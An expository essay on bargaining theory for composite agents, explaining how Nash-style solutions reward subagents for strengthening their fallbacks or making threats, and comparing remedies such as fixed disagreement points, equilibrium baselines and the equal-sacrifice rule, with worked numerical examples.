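# Bargaining Rules That Remove Incentives for Subagents to Strengthen Their Fallback Positions

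## How subagents bargain and why a stronger fallback pays

A composite agent's choices are settled among several subagents, each with its own preferences. Families, firms and coalition governments are examples, and a person torn between two aims can be modeled as one too. One way to predict what a composite agent will do is to treat its subagents as negotiators and use bargaining theory, a branch of game theory that goes back to the mathematician John Nash, to compute the deal they would reach.

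Under the standard theory, a subagent's share of the deal depends on what would happen if there were no deal. A subagent can therefore gain by spending effort to strengthen its fallback position, even if it never uses it, while the composite agent gets nothing for the effort. Writers in economics, political philosophy and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are) have proposed several rules that would remove or shrink this gain, all by adjusting the same small piece of mathematics.

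### The parts of a bargain

Suppose a person has twelve free hours on a Saturday, and one part of her wants to work while another wants to play. Each part cares only about the hours spent on its own activity, and values the tenth hour as much as the first. The *feasible set* is everything the two parts could jointly bring about, which here is any combination of work and play hours that totals twelve or less.

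If the two parts cannot agree, she works for two hours, plays for four, and dithers for the other six, which neither part values. Each part's *fallback* is what it would actually get if bargaining failed, here two hours of work for one and four hours of play for the other. The *disagreement point* is the list of payoffs, one per subagent, from which a bargaining rule measures gains. Standard theory sets it equal to the real fallbacks, but a rule could measure gains from other payoffs. The *surplus* is what agreement adds over the disagreement point, here the six hours she would have spent dithering.

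The parts need a rule for dividing those six hours. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much each of two people should expect from the opportunity to make a deal, and listed conditions that any reasonable answer would meet. No available alternative should be better for both people than the chosen deal. The units used to measure each person's utility should not affect the outcome. Two parties in identical positions should gain equally. If the parties would choose a deal from a list of options, they should still choose it when other options are removed. Only one rule meets all these conditions. It selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. This outcome is called the *Nash bargaining solution*.

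On the Saturday, the rule maximises (work − 2) × (play − 4). Five hours of work and seven of play give 3 × 3 = 9, while an even split of the day gives only 4 × 2 = 8. Each part gains three hours over its fallback, and the play part ends up with two more hours than the work part because its fallback was two hours higher. Nash found that two people who can pay each other in money also make equal profits, whatever each had at the start.

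Nash took the condition about identical positions to mean that the parties have equal bargaining skill. Without that condition, the rule can include *weights*, numbers that set how much each subagent's gains count. The weights sum to one, and the rule raises each subagent's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying. If the work part has a weight of two thirds, it gets four of the six surplus hours, and each part ends up with six hours of the day.

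### What a stronger position is worth

For a pot of any size that the subagents can divide as they like, and on which their utilities are linear (each further unit is worth the same as the last), the solution has a short formula. Let S be the pot, dᵢ the disagreement payoff of subagent i, wᵢ its weight, xᵢ its share, and D the sum of all the disagreement payoffs. The rule maximises the product of the terms (xᵢ − dᵢ) raised to the power wᵢ, or equivalently the sum of the terms wᵢ log(xᵢ − dᵢ). At the maximum, moving a sliver of the pot from one subagent to another cannot raise that sum, so the ratio wᵢ/(xᵢ − dᵢ) must be the same for everybody. Gains are therefore proportional to weights. Since the gains together make up the surplus S − D, and the weights sum to one, each gain is wᵢ(S − D), and

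xᵢ = dᵢ + wᵢ(S − D).

Each subagent receives its disagreement payoff plus a share of the surplus set by its weight. When the disagreement point equals the subagents' real fallbacks, a subagent can strengthen its position in two ways, which increase its payoff at different rates.

It can raise its own fallback. One more unit there adds a full unit to dᵢ but also shrinks the surplus by one, and the subagent would have received wᵢ of that lost unit. The net gain is 1 − wᵢ. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a commercial case with equal weights. A manufacturer can sell through a distributor or, less profitably, to an outside buyer. Once the outside price exceeds the cost of production, every further dollar that the outside buyer would pay puts 50 cents in the manufacturer's pocket and takes 50 cents from the distributor, although the manufacturer never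 sells to the outside buyer. (If the outside price climbs above what the distributor can earn, there is nothing left to bargain over and the manufacturer keeps everything.)

A subagent can also gain by lowering a rival's fallback. Taking one unit off the rival's fallback leaves dᵢ unchanged and raises the surplus by one, and the subagent collects wᵢ of that increase. The pot is the same size as before, and the surplus grows only because the rival now has more to lose.

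When two subagents have equal weight, each gains half an hour for every hour it adds to its own fallback or removes from the other's. When the weights differ, the subagent with the larger weight gains more by weakening the other's fallback than by strengthening its own. Suppose again that the work part has a weight of two thirds and starts with six hours. If it joins a Saturday study group that would guarantee three hours of work on a day without a settlement, instead of two, its share rises by a third of an hour. If it instead hides the games console, so that a day without a settlement would contain three hours of play instead of four, its share rises by two thirds of an hour.

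The number of subagents also matters. With ten subagents of equal weight, one of them gains 0.9 units by raising its own fallback by one unit, but only 0.1 by lowering a rival's fallback by the same amount, while the eight bystanders gain 0.8 between them. So one would expect a composite agent with many subagents to suffer more from subagents building up their own fallbacks, and one with a dominant subagent to suffer more from that subagent's attacks on the others' fallbacks. A rule that deals with one of these problems won't necessarily deal with the other.

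In his 1950 model, Nash ruled out attacks by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That may be reasonable for two people considering swapping a pen for a book, but it is much less so for the parts of one person, which share a body, a calendar and a bank account.

The formula relies on linear utilities and a divisible good that the subagents can transfer, such as money for firms, or perhaps hours or attention for the parts of a person. With nonlinear utilities the rates change, but improving its own fallback still never reduces what a subagent gets under the Nash solution.

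### The running example: arming for a fight that never comes

So far, a subagent could strengthen its fallback position without giving anything up. Suppose now that it must give something up to do so. The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

Two subagents with equal weights bargain over a pot of 100. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the winner gets 80 and the loser gets nothing. Before they bargain, each decides how much to spend on arming. In a person, arming might mean building up habits, commitments or excuses that would help a subagent win an open struggle. A subagent's chance of winning is its share of the total spent on arming, or one half if neither spends anything. Whatever a subagent spends is subtracted from its own payoff, whether or not they fight.

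Call the two amounts a and b. The fallback of the subagent that spends a is its chance of winning times the prize, 80a/(a + b), and its rival's fallback is 80b/(a + b). The two always sum to 80, so the surplus is always 20, and each subagent takes 10 of it. The subagent that spends a therefore ends with

80a/(a + b) + 10 − a.

The last unit a subagent spends on arming brings in 80b/(a + b)². It keeps spending until this return falls to 1, the amount spent. The rival faces the same problem, so a = b, the condition becomes 80/(4a) = 1, and each spends 20. Their chances are then even, each fallback is 40, and each share is 50, which leaves each subagent with 30 after subtracting what it spent on arms.

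If neither had armed, the chances would also have been even, and each would have kept 50. Arming uses up 40 of the 100 without changing the even split.

Bargaining saves the 20 units that a fight would destroy. If the two had armed and then fought, each would have expected 40 less the 20 it spent on arming, which is 20. But bargaining does not reduce what each subagent spends preparing to fight, and neither can fix this on its own. If one disarms while the other still spends 20, the unarmed subagent has a fallback of zero and gets 10, while the armed one nets 70. Mutual disarmament would not last either, because a subagent that spends one unit against an unarmed rival is certain to win a fight, and so nets 89 instead of 50.

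In the example, a subagent gains strength both by raising its own fallback and by lowering its rival's. One extra percentage point of winning probability adds 0.8 to its own fallback, which is worth 0.4 to it, and takes 0.8 off the rival's fallback, which is worth another 0.4. Together these gains equal the full 0.8, so the subagents arm as heavily as if they expected to fight. The weights do not affect this, because a subagent with weight wᵢ ends up with its fallback plus 20wᵢ, and arming does not change the 20wᵢ.

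Kalai and Kalai give an example with the same structure. Two professional wrestlers compete for a prize of 1,000 dollars, and the promoter will add 500 dollars, divided evenly, if they put on a choreographed show instead of a real fight. If the first wrestler would win a real fight with probability p, their solution gives him 1000p + 250 dollars, which is his expected winnings from the real fight plus half of the bonus. Raising his chance of winning by ten percentage points therefore earns him another 100 dollars, even though the real fight never takes place. The example leaves out the cost of training. Other economists include such costs. For example, in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002), the parties acquire "guns" by using labour that would otherwise produce something.

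### Threats

Here, a *threat* is an act that a subagent would take if bargaining failed, chosen because the prospect of it improves the subagent's share. Arming uses up resources in advance, whereas a threat may use no resources unless the subagent carries it out.

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his 1950 bargaining theory to situations in which threats can play a role. In the model, each party first names the strategy it will follow if there is no agreement. The payoffs from playing these strategies against each other become the disagreement point, which the parties then use to apply the Nash bargaining solution. Both parties know this in advance, so each picks the strategy that will get it the best final deal. The parties must also be able to commit to their strategies. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1972), quoted by Kalai and Kalai, call threats variable when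 each side can commit to a retaliatory strategy of its choice, and fixed when the situation itself determines what happens without an agreement.

The share formula shows which threats a party will choose. With two parties and equal weights it rearranges to

x₁ = S/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Half of the pot is out of reach of any threat. The rest depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. So each party looks for the strategy that leaves it furthest ahead of the other, or least far behind, and has no reason to care how well off that strategy would leave it in absolute terms. (With unequal weights, party 1 maximises (1 − w₁)d₁ − w₁d₂. The larger its weight, the more of its own payoff it will put at stake to hurt its rival.)

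In the Saturday example with equal weights, the play part got seven hours. Suppose it can commit to keeping her up all Friday night unless the two parts reach a settlement. Without a settlement, she would be too tired to work at all and would play for three hours instead of four. The play part would lose one hour if it carried out the threat, but the work part would lose two. The threat therefore widens the gap between their fallbacks by an hour, which raises the play part's share to seven and a half hours.

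Kalai and Kalai (2011) illustrate the calculation with two hot-dog vendors in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, a four-page summary of their theory. The town has 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. Vendor 1 makes 3 dollars per customer and vendor 2 makes 1 dollar. If both choose the same place, they split its customers equally. If they act independently, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns 300 dollars and vendor 2 earns 100. In the best joint plan, vendor 1 goes to the beach and vendor 2 goes to the airport, for a total of 680 dollars.

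Their method separates any such game into two others. In the cooperative game, both players receive the average of the two original payoffs, so they choose the cell with the highest average, which is worth 340 dollars to each. In the competitive game, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player makes its worst case as good as possible, which is the standard solution for such games. Both vendors go to the beach, and vendor 1 gets 100 dollars while vendor 2 gets minus 100. Adding the results of the two games gives 440 dollars for vendor 1 and 240 for vendor 2. To reach these totals, the vendors carry out the plan from the cooperative game, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 160 dollars.

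This sum of cooperative and competitive parts is the *CoCo value*. Its competitive game is the same as the contest over d₁ − d₂. For two players who can pay each other in money, Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value coincides with Nash's variable-threat solution and with the other leading solutions of that family, by Howard Raiffa, Selten, and Ehud Kalai with Robert Rosenthal. Because these independent theories agree, it is reasonable to treat the CoCo value as the standard answer. But if that answer is objectionable, switching from one of these theories to another will not help.

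The worst either vendor can do to the other is sell hot dogs at the beach, which they would do anyway, so rewarding a stronger fallback seems harmless in their case. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the rationality forum LessWrong, considers players with more options. One of two players acquires an option that costs nothing to use and has no value to its owner in itself, but that the other player would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid. The option lowers the other player's disagreement payoff by 1,000 dollars, so at equal weights the owner collects 500 dollars for leaving it unused. Such a rule gives everyone a reason to invent "increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes" purely for use in negotiations.

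The CoCo value does limit this. Kalai and Kalai compare two small games in which the second player has no choices. In both, the first player can produce a payoff of 2 for each of them. In one game, she can instead cut the other's payoff to zero without hurting herself, and this threat moves the settlement from (2, 2) to (3, 1). In the other game, cutting his payoff to zero would also take her own below zero. She would lose more than he would, and the settlement stays at (2, 2). An older method, which they use for comparison, looks separately at what each player could secure alone. It gives the first player 3 in both games, regardless of how much the punishment would hurt her. Under the CoCo value, then, threats that would hurt their maker more than the target gain her nothing. Threats that would do their maker little harm can still improve her settlement, and the parts of one person may have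 many such threats.

The CoCo value is defined only for two players, because the competitive game has no agreed solution for three or more. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value for strategic games that agrees with the CoCo value when there are two players. In the many-player version that Diffractor uses, payoffs depend on hypothetical contests in which the players split into two coalitions and each coalition tries to maximize its lead over the other. An option that harms others therefore helps its owner in every contest where the owner can use it against someone in the opposing coalition.

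### The axiom that makes threats pay

Kalai and Kalai also prove that the CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies a short list of axioms, five for games without private information. The players obtain the largest total available. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value. If one player does better than the other in every possible outcome, that player's value is at least as large as the other's. Adding an option that only mixes existing options does not change either player's value. Gaining an option never hurts the player who gains it, which they call monotonicity in actions.

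Anyone who wants to stop rewarding threats has to give up at least one of these, and Diffractor identifies the last. The proof first supposes that the first player has only one strategy, the one that keeps her furthest ahead of her opponent. He has to take her behaviour as given, and it is reasonable for him to accept terms that give her at least her CoCo value. If she then regains her other options, monotonicity implies that she cannot end up with less. The same argument applies to him, and since the two values add up to the whole total, both must get exactly their CoCo value. The weak step is restoring her options. A person might well pay a great deal to somebody who had no alternative to a harmful course of action, but it does not follow that he should pay the same to somebody who could just as easily do something else.

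Diffractor adds that a disagreement point built from such threats is hard to believe, because the threatening player chose her strategy only because she expected a deal. If negotiations sometimes failed, she would soon wish she had committed to something else.

There is still a serious argument for monotonicity in actions. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, two neighbours share a lawn that one of them needs to water. Whoever waters gets a benefit of 1 and the other gets 5, so the CoCo value has one of them water and receive 2 from the other, which leaves both with 3. Then the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks. If the solution now let him keep his 5 while the first neighbour watered for 1, each would have had a reason to break his own sprinkler first. Monotonicity in actions removes that incentive. The axiom therefore rewards people for acquiring weapons but also stops them from gaining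 by disabling themselves, and a rule that drops it needs another way to prevent such gains.

Kalai and Kalai do not claim that their answer suits every case. If the first neighbour owns the lawn and the second merely likes to look at it, they allow that it may seem unfair for the owner to charge the other neighbour for watering her own grass, and that the plain outcome of 1 and 5 may be more reasonable. The payoffs are identical in both stories, but the neighbours are entitled to different things when there is no agreement, and the payoff table does not show those entitlements.

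### Breaking the link

In the formula xᵢ = dᵢ + wᵢ(S − D), a subagent's real strength affects its share only because standard theory sets the disagreement payoffs dᵢ equal to the real fallbacks. Whoever designs the rule can choose other values. If the running example fixed both disagreement payoffs at 40 regardless of who had armed, each subagent would receive 50 whatever it spent, so neither would have a reason to spend anything.

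A subagent's strength can also affect the bargain through the weights. Suppose the two subagents in the running example set their weights equal to their chances of winning a fight, on the theory that the stronger party deserves more of the surplus. Each subagent's share then becomes 100 times its chance of winning. Each raises its arming from 20 to 25 and nets 25 instead of 30. Fixing the weights but not the disagreement point would only bring each subagent's net back to 30.

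Each proposed remedy targets one or both of these links. Some keep the disagreement point fixed when the real fallbacks change, some reduce the influence of the real fallbacks, and others set the weights before anyone knows which subagent will be strong. None of them changes what would happen in a fight, so a subagent whose real fallback is better than its share may still prefer to walk away.

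## Fixing the disagreement point in advance

A *fixed disagreement point* is a list of payoffs that the designers of a bargaining rule write into it on a set date. If a subagent's real fallback improves or collapses after that date, the list stays the same. Let fᵢ be the payoff on the list for subagent i, and F the sum of the whole list. The share formula becomes

xᵢ = fᵢ + wᵢ(S − F).

Arming after the date does not change the right-hand side, so a subagent gains nothing from it. A subagent can still raise its share by enlarging the pot, because it collects wᵢ of every unit it adds. But the rule needs a provision for when the pot becomes too small to cover the list. If the pot in the arming example shrank from 100 to 70, a list that gave each subagent 40 would exceed it, leaving no surplus to divide.

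A composite agent also keeps facing new choices, and a list of disagreement payoffs drawn up for Saturdays doesn't help it choose a career. Designers may therefore prefer to fix a recipe for computing the disagreement point and apply it to each choice. Even if the recipe ignores the subagents' real fallbacks, it can still depend on other things they control, such as the available options or their own preferences. Most of the proposals below could be used either once, to set fixed payoffs, or as a recipe for every choice.

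### The status quo, or nothing for anyone

The simplest list records what each subagent would get on the founding date if there were no deal. On the Saturday, that means two hours for the work part and four for the play part. If the work part later joined a study group or hid the games console, its listed share would stay the same. But the play part would also keep its two-hour lead permanently, however it got it. The economist James Buchanan defends a starting point of this kind in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He argues that people can only reach agreements from their current positions, and that the strong will not sign one that ignores their strength.

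A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* suggests that the disagreement point could be based on what happened when bargaining broke down in the past, since nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided. A subagent would then have a reason to strengthen its fallback position for those breakdowns, and perhaps to provoke a few when the timing suited it.

Another option is to set every subagent's disagreement payoff to zero. Each subagent then gets wᵢS, which is six hours in the Saturday example and 50 in the arming example, and nobody's fallback matters before or after the date. But Nash's rule does not depend on where each subagent's utility scale starts, so "zero" has to refer to a particular outcome, and somebody has to choose it.

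Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same choice in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They treat the moral theories a person is unsure between as parties to a bargain, each weighted by her credence in it (how probable she thinks it is). Because the bargaining is a metaphor, there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so any disagreement point that leads to sensible verdicts will do. They list several candidates without committing to any. One is an outcome chosen from outside the problem, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Another is the *anti-utopia point*, which gives each theory the lowest payoff it could get from any available option.

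The anti-utopia point does not depend on real fallbacks, but it rewards a subagent for making horrible options available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and has four applications. He is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | Value on the all-species theory | Value on the humans-only theory |
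|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credence is evenly split. Without the rat application, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0), and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease, with a product of gains of 5 × 9 = 45. When the rat application arrives, the all-species theory's entry in that point drops to −50. Eradication then scores 65 × 9 = 585 and cash scores 60 × 10 = 600, so the Nash solution switches to cash. The all-species theory loses five units because of an application that neither theory recommends funding.

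Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to compute the anti-utopia point from the Pareto efficient options only, which excludes the rat experiment. This rules out options that are bad for everyone, but not a harmful option from which one theory gains slightly. If the humans-only theory ranked the rat experiment slightly above cash, the experiment would be Pareto efficient, the entry would return to −50, and the outcome would again be cash.

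An arbitrary disagreement point can do as much damage as a threat, because it can override the theories' weights. Suppose that a theory with 99% of the credence favours one option and a theory with 1% favours another. Suppose also that, for the 1% theory, disagreement is exactly as bad as losing, while for the 99% theory, losing is one unit worse than winning and disagreement is more than 99 units worse than losing. By the condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive, the bargaining solution then selects the 1% theory's favourite outright.

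### A lottery over favourites

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also list the *random-dictator point*, where one party is drawn at random, with probability equal to its weight, and its favourite outcome is carried out. On the Saturday, with equal weights, a coin toss would decide whether she spends all twelve hours working or all twelve playing, which is worth six hours on average to each part. When subagents with linear utilities divide a pot, the lottery gives each an expected wᵢS. This leaves no surplus to bargain over, and the shares are the same as with a baseline of zero. Bargaining improves on the lottery only when there is a compromise that everyone prefers to it.

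Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, build a similar lottery into a voting procedure. They imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They favour this method because it stops a majority from always getting its way. If the delegates reach no deal and vote for their favourites, the result is the random-dictator lottery. That lottery is then both the disagreement point and the real fallback, since a moral theory cannot leave the parliament and do better elsewhere.

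In their main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that favours pork pie, 30% in one that favours linguine with clams, and 10% in one that favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% is in a theory that forbids pork but permits the other two dishes. Without a deal, the pie has a 40% chance of being chosen. The linguine's chance could be anything from 30% to 50%, depending on how the anti-pork delegates vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random-dictator point is undefined if a theory has several favourites and the other theories are not indifferent between them.

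Ties like this also make threats possible. A subagent with two equally good favourites can announce that, if drawn, it will choose the one that is worse for its rival. If that outcome is worse by h, the rival's entry falls by wᵢh and the subagent's share rises by wᵢ²h. At equal weights, the subagent gains a quarter of the harm, compared with half when it attacks a real fallback directly. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong post, includes a description of the model which stipulates that delegates do not blackmail each other, but notes that it does not fully specify what this forbids.

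### What each party would do for its own sake

Diffractor proposes measuring gains relative to an equilibrium. Without a deal, each party does whatever is best for itself given what the other is doing, and doesn't hurt the other just to improve its bargaining position. Such strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but Diffractor prefers a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the parties may also act on a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, as long as neither would gain by ignoring it. Parties who can carry out a joint plan can presumably share a signal too, and correlated equilibria are much easier to compute. The parties then split the surplus evenly.

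*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023), a study of cooperation between distant agents who cannot communicate, gives an example of how much the choice of disagreement point can matter. In a two-player game, both players get 3 if each looks after itself. The second player also has an action that would leave it with 2 and the first player with −3 at best. It would never take this action for its own sake, but if it can commit to the action as a threat, the Nash solution gives 2.5 to the first player and 4.75 to the second. The first player then does worse than if the two had never bargained. If the disagreement point is instead the equilibrium, where both get 3, the Nash solution gives each player 4.

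In the Saturday example, the play part's threat to keep her up all Friday night would not affect the equilibrium baseline, because the play part would lose an hour by carrying it out. The work part would still gain from joining a study group if the designers recompute the baseline each week. The equilibrium baseline also would not stop the arms race. Two subagents that expect to fight will arm for it, so in the equilibrium of the arming example they fight after each has spent 20.

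Threats that cost nothing to carry out can also survive. In Diffractor's 1,000-dollar example, the owner of the harmful option loses nothing by using it, so there is an equilibrium in which she uses it and another in which she doesn't. Diffractor acknowledges that the recipe usually produces a whole set of possible disagreement points and that there is no agreed way to pick a fair one. (Diffractor later proposed a different remedy, ROSE points, which reduces the influence of the fallback instead.)

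With three or more parties, someone also has to decide what each coalition could achieve on its own. Diffractor leaves this open, including whether a coalition should expect the other parties to act together or separately. Treutlein describes a game in which three parties get 5, 5 and 15 if each acts alone. The first two could cooperate and get 8 each, leaving the third with 5, so they have no reason to accept a deal that guarantees the third its 15. Treutlein suggests setting each party's disagreement payoff to the best it can secure when the others, alone or in coalitions, choose whichever of their own efficient plans is worst for it. In this game, each party's disagreement payoff would be 5.

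Moral theories can have an equilibrium baseline as well. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine Jane, who gives equal credence to a theory that tells her to fund fertility treatment and one that tells her to fund contraception. If each theory controlled half of her savings, each would fund its own project whatever the other did, and the two projects would cancel out. Both theories would prefer her to spend the money on malaria nets. The equilibrium baseline is worth nothing to either theory here, so neither has an advantage and they can easily agree on the nets.

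The main argument for the equilibrium baseline is that a party whose threat failed would wish it had committed to something else. One commenter on Diffractor's post objects that this assumes "updateful" agents, who decide what is best after they learn that talks have broken down. Under updateless or functional decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that works out best overall and follows it even when doing so hurts. If a policy of punishing refusals gets good deals, such an agent will carry out the punishment without regret. Diffractor had argued that in Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver with no steering wheel gets better terms than one who could swerve. The commenter replies that a driver with a working wheel can still adopt the policy of driving straight on if bargaining fails.

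This objection shows that threats aren't always bluffs, but it doesn't follow that anyone should reward them. An agent that chooses policies in advance can also choose to give nothing to anyone who threatens it, and a policy of threatening such an agent gains nothing. Treutlein holds that rational agents should not give in to coercion, and that people often cannot commit to harmful acts. So designers who choose the equilibrium baseline need a reason that still holds when threats are credible, such as the waste that rewarding threats would cause.

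### A baseline without coercion

Buchanan starts from people living without law. They divide their effort between producing goods, taking other people's and defending their own, until nobody can gain by shifting effort from one activity to another. He calls the resulting holdings the natural distribution. People then agree to disarm and share what they save. The arming example has this structure, with natural holdings of 40 each before the cost of the arms. Buchanan accepts that, when strength is very unequal, the agreement may resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive.

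The philosopher David Gauthier rejects this baseline in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), using a story about masters who keep slaves by force. The force is burdensome for the masters and painful for the slaves. Starting from actual power, both sides would therefore gain from a bargain in which the masters stop using force and the slaves agree to go on serving voluntarily. But when the masters free the slaves under this bargain, the slaves promptly stop serving.

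Gauthier's reasoning can be set out in five steps.

1. An agreement is only worth making with people who will keep it.
2. It is rational to keep a costly agreement only if being the sort of person who keeps such agreements is better for you than not being that sort of person.
3. Under the agreement, the slaves would give up their labour, and the masters would provide nothing in exchange except an end to the force. Gauthier calls this an unproductive transfer.
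4. People who go on making unproductive transfers after the force has ended do worse for it, and invite others to coerce them first and bargain later.
5. Masters therefore cannot expect freed slaves to comply, and anyone who wants willing cooperation has to bargain from a position that excludes the proceeds of coercion.

Gauthier defines that position by adapting a condition from John Locke. Nobody may improve their own situation through dealings that worsen someone else's, where "worsen" means leaving that person worse off than they would have been in the other's absence. Gauthier divides the gains by his own rule instead of Nash's, but the baseline can be combined with either. Under this baseline, a party still benefits from strength that harms nobody, such as an outside buyer for the manufacturer or a study group for the work part.

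The fourth step is the most doubtful. If the masters can bring the whips back, the freed slaves have a good reason to keep serving, which is roughly why Buchanan thinks such agreements last. Gauthier's conclusion holds best when the power to coerce disappears for good, but the parts of one person rarely lose their power over each other, since the play part, for example, can always keep her up on some later Friday.

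The slaves might benefit from being disposed to keep the bargain even if the masters would lose their power. If the masters can tell which slaves will comply, and will free only those, then a slave who will comply escapes the whip. Gauthier can answer that slaves known to reject coercive terms would get better ones. That is true if the masters adjust to the slaves, but a master known to reject fair terms could make the same argument in reverse, and rationality alone does not settle which side should give way.

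Imagining each party without the other also creates a practical problem. The work part and the play part would each presumably have all twelve hours of Saturday if the other didn't exist, so their baselines would total 24 hours, which no agreement could match. Gauthier's condition lets people worsen someone else's situation when that is the only way to avoid worsening their own, but this exception permits each part to take hours from the other without determining how many. His baseline works much better for people who could have lived apart than for subagents who share a body.

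### Arming before the date

A fixed list removes the gain from arming after the founding date but may increase the gain from arming before it. Suppose that in the arming example, the designers announce the date in advance, record the status quo on that day, and use it for ten bargains. An extra percentage point of winning probability on that day now helps in ten bargains instead of one, so each subagent spends 200 on arms instead of 20. The ten bargains yield 1,000 in total, of which each subagent receives 500 and nets 300 after arming. Each would also net 300 from ten separate bargains without a fixed point, so the rule makes the wasteful spending happen earlier without reducing it.

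Designers can avoid this by backdating the list to a time before anyone expected one. That probably works only once, because subagents who have seen one surprise list will keep some arms ready for the next.

If the date for fixing the baseline is announced in advance, an equilibrium baseline is no better than the status quo at discouraging subagents from arming beforehand, because they would use the weapons they already own in a fight, and the equilibrium reflects the resulting odds. Arming doesn't affect a baseline of zero. The anti-utopia and random-dictator points are unaffected by arms that only change the odds in a fight, but they give subagents a reason to spend the last weeks before the date looking for options their rivals would hate. Gauthier's baseline would exclude the arms if the designers could recognise them, so subagents would try to make their arms look like self-improvement.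 Some would also waste real effort on outside options they never intend to use, as a manufacturer wastes money courting a buyer it will never sell to.

### Changing preferences before the date

Another comment on Diffractor's post points out that an equilibrium baseline gives agents a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Treutlein's two-player game shows how much an agent could gain by doing so. The second player's harmful action was no threat under the equilibrium baseline, because taking it left that player with 2 when it could have had 3. Now suppose that the second player acquires a taste for the action worth an extra 1.5. The action becomes its best response, the equilibrium moves to −3 for the first player and 3.5 for the second, and the Nash solution moves from 4 each to 2 and 5. The second player never takes the action under the Nash solution, but it gets more than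 the 4.75 it got with an open threat. The commenter does not consider this objection to the baseline very strong, because, as far as they know, the scheme does not encourage honest reporting of preferences anyway.

Other baselines have the same weakness to different degrees. Under the random-dictator point, a subagent gains by coming to favour an outcome that its rival hates. Under Gauthier's point, a subagent that becomes easily hurt can complain that more of the others' actions make it worse off. Even a list of past outcomes is not entirely safe. If the list records two hours of work, four of play and six of dithering, a play subagent that learns to enjoy dithering raises its payoff from the list without changing what the list records. The same change would raise its payoff from a baseline of zero if "nothing" meant an idle day.

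Designers could prevent all of this by recording the subagents' preferences along with the outcomes on the founding date, and using those preferences in every later bargain. As long as the date came as a surprise, no subagent could gain by changing its preferences. But the composite agent would then keep acting on the recorded preferences even if its subagents' preferences had honestly changed.

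## Rules that give the fallback less influence

A fixed disagreement point does not reflect any later change in the subagents' positions, including honest ones. Other rules use the real fallbacks but change the shares less when the fallbacks change. A subagent then still has a reason to strengthen its position, but it should put less effort into it.

### Measuring sacrifices instead of gains

Anbarci and colleagues compare three rules in a model where two parties claim the same land. Each party also has land and labour of its own that nobody can take. Each first divides its labour between making guns and producing "butter", the only thing anyone consumes. The parties then either fight, with the winner taking all the disputed land, or divide that land by a rule they both knew in advance. Making guns raises a party's chance of winning a fight, and so improves its fallback, but leaves less labour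 for butter whether or not they fight. The same model could describe a lawsuit, with legal fees in place of guns.

The more land a party has, the less butter an extra acre adds. Each party would therefore rather have half the land than an even chance of getting all of it, so some divisions are better for both than fighting. A party's *ideal payoff* is the most it can get from a division that leaves its rival no worse off than in a fight. The three rules use fallbacks and ideal payoffs differently.

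- *Split-the-surplus* gives both parties the same gain over their fallbacks.
- *Equal sacrifice* leaves both parties the same distance below their ideal payoffs.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, named after the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, moves both parties the same fraction of the way from fallback to ideal.

An invented example shows how much the rules' results can differ. Two subagents divide 100 units of a resource, and each gets a utility of 10√x from x units, so 100 units give a utility of 100 and 36 units give 60. If both fallbacks are zero, every rule gives each subagent 50 units. Now one subagent raises its fallback to a utility of 60.

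| Rule | Units for the subagent with the fallback of 60 |
|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 88 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 76 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 74 |
| Equal sacrifice | 64 |

Under equal sacrifice, the higher fallback matters only because it lowers the rival's ideal payoff. When one subagent raises its fallback by 60, its rival can no longer hope for all 100 units and must leave 36 of them. These are the units the rival would value least, so its ideal payoff falls by only 20, from 100 to 80. The rule then gives the subagent with the higher fallback a utility of 80 and the rival a utility of 60, each 20 below its ideal.

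Anbarci and colleagues use the same effect to prove that identical parties arm most under split-the-surplus, less under Kalai-Smorodinsky and least under equal sacrifice. Identical parties each get half the disputed land under all three rules, and each gun always takes the same amount of butter to make, so the rules can differ only in how far one more gun would shift the division. Under split-the-surplus, the gun shifts the division directly by widening the gap between the fallbacks. Under equal sacrifice, it lowers the rival's fallback, which lets the gun's owner claim more land at its ideal. But the owner already has most of the land at that point, so the extra land adds less butter for it than it would for the rival, which has little. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the shift is a weighted average of the shifts under the other two rules. Because each party gets half the land under every rule,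 both end up with the most butter under equal sacrifice, where they make the fewest guns.

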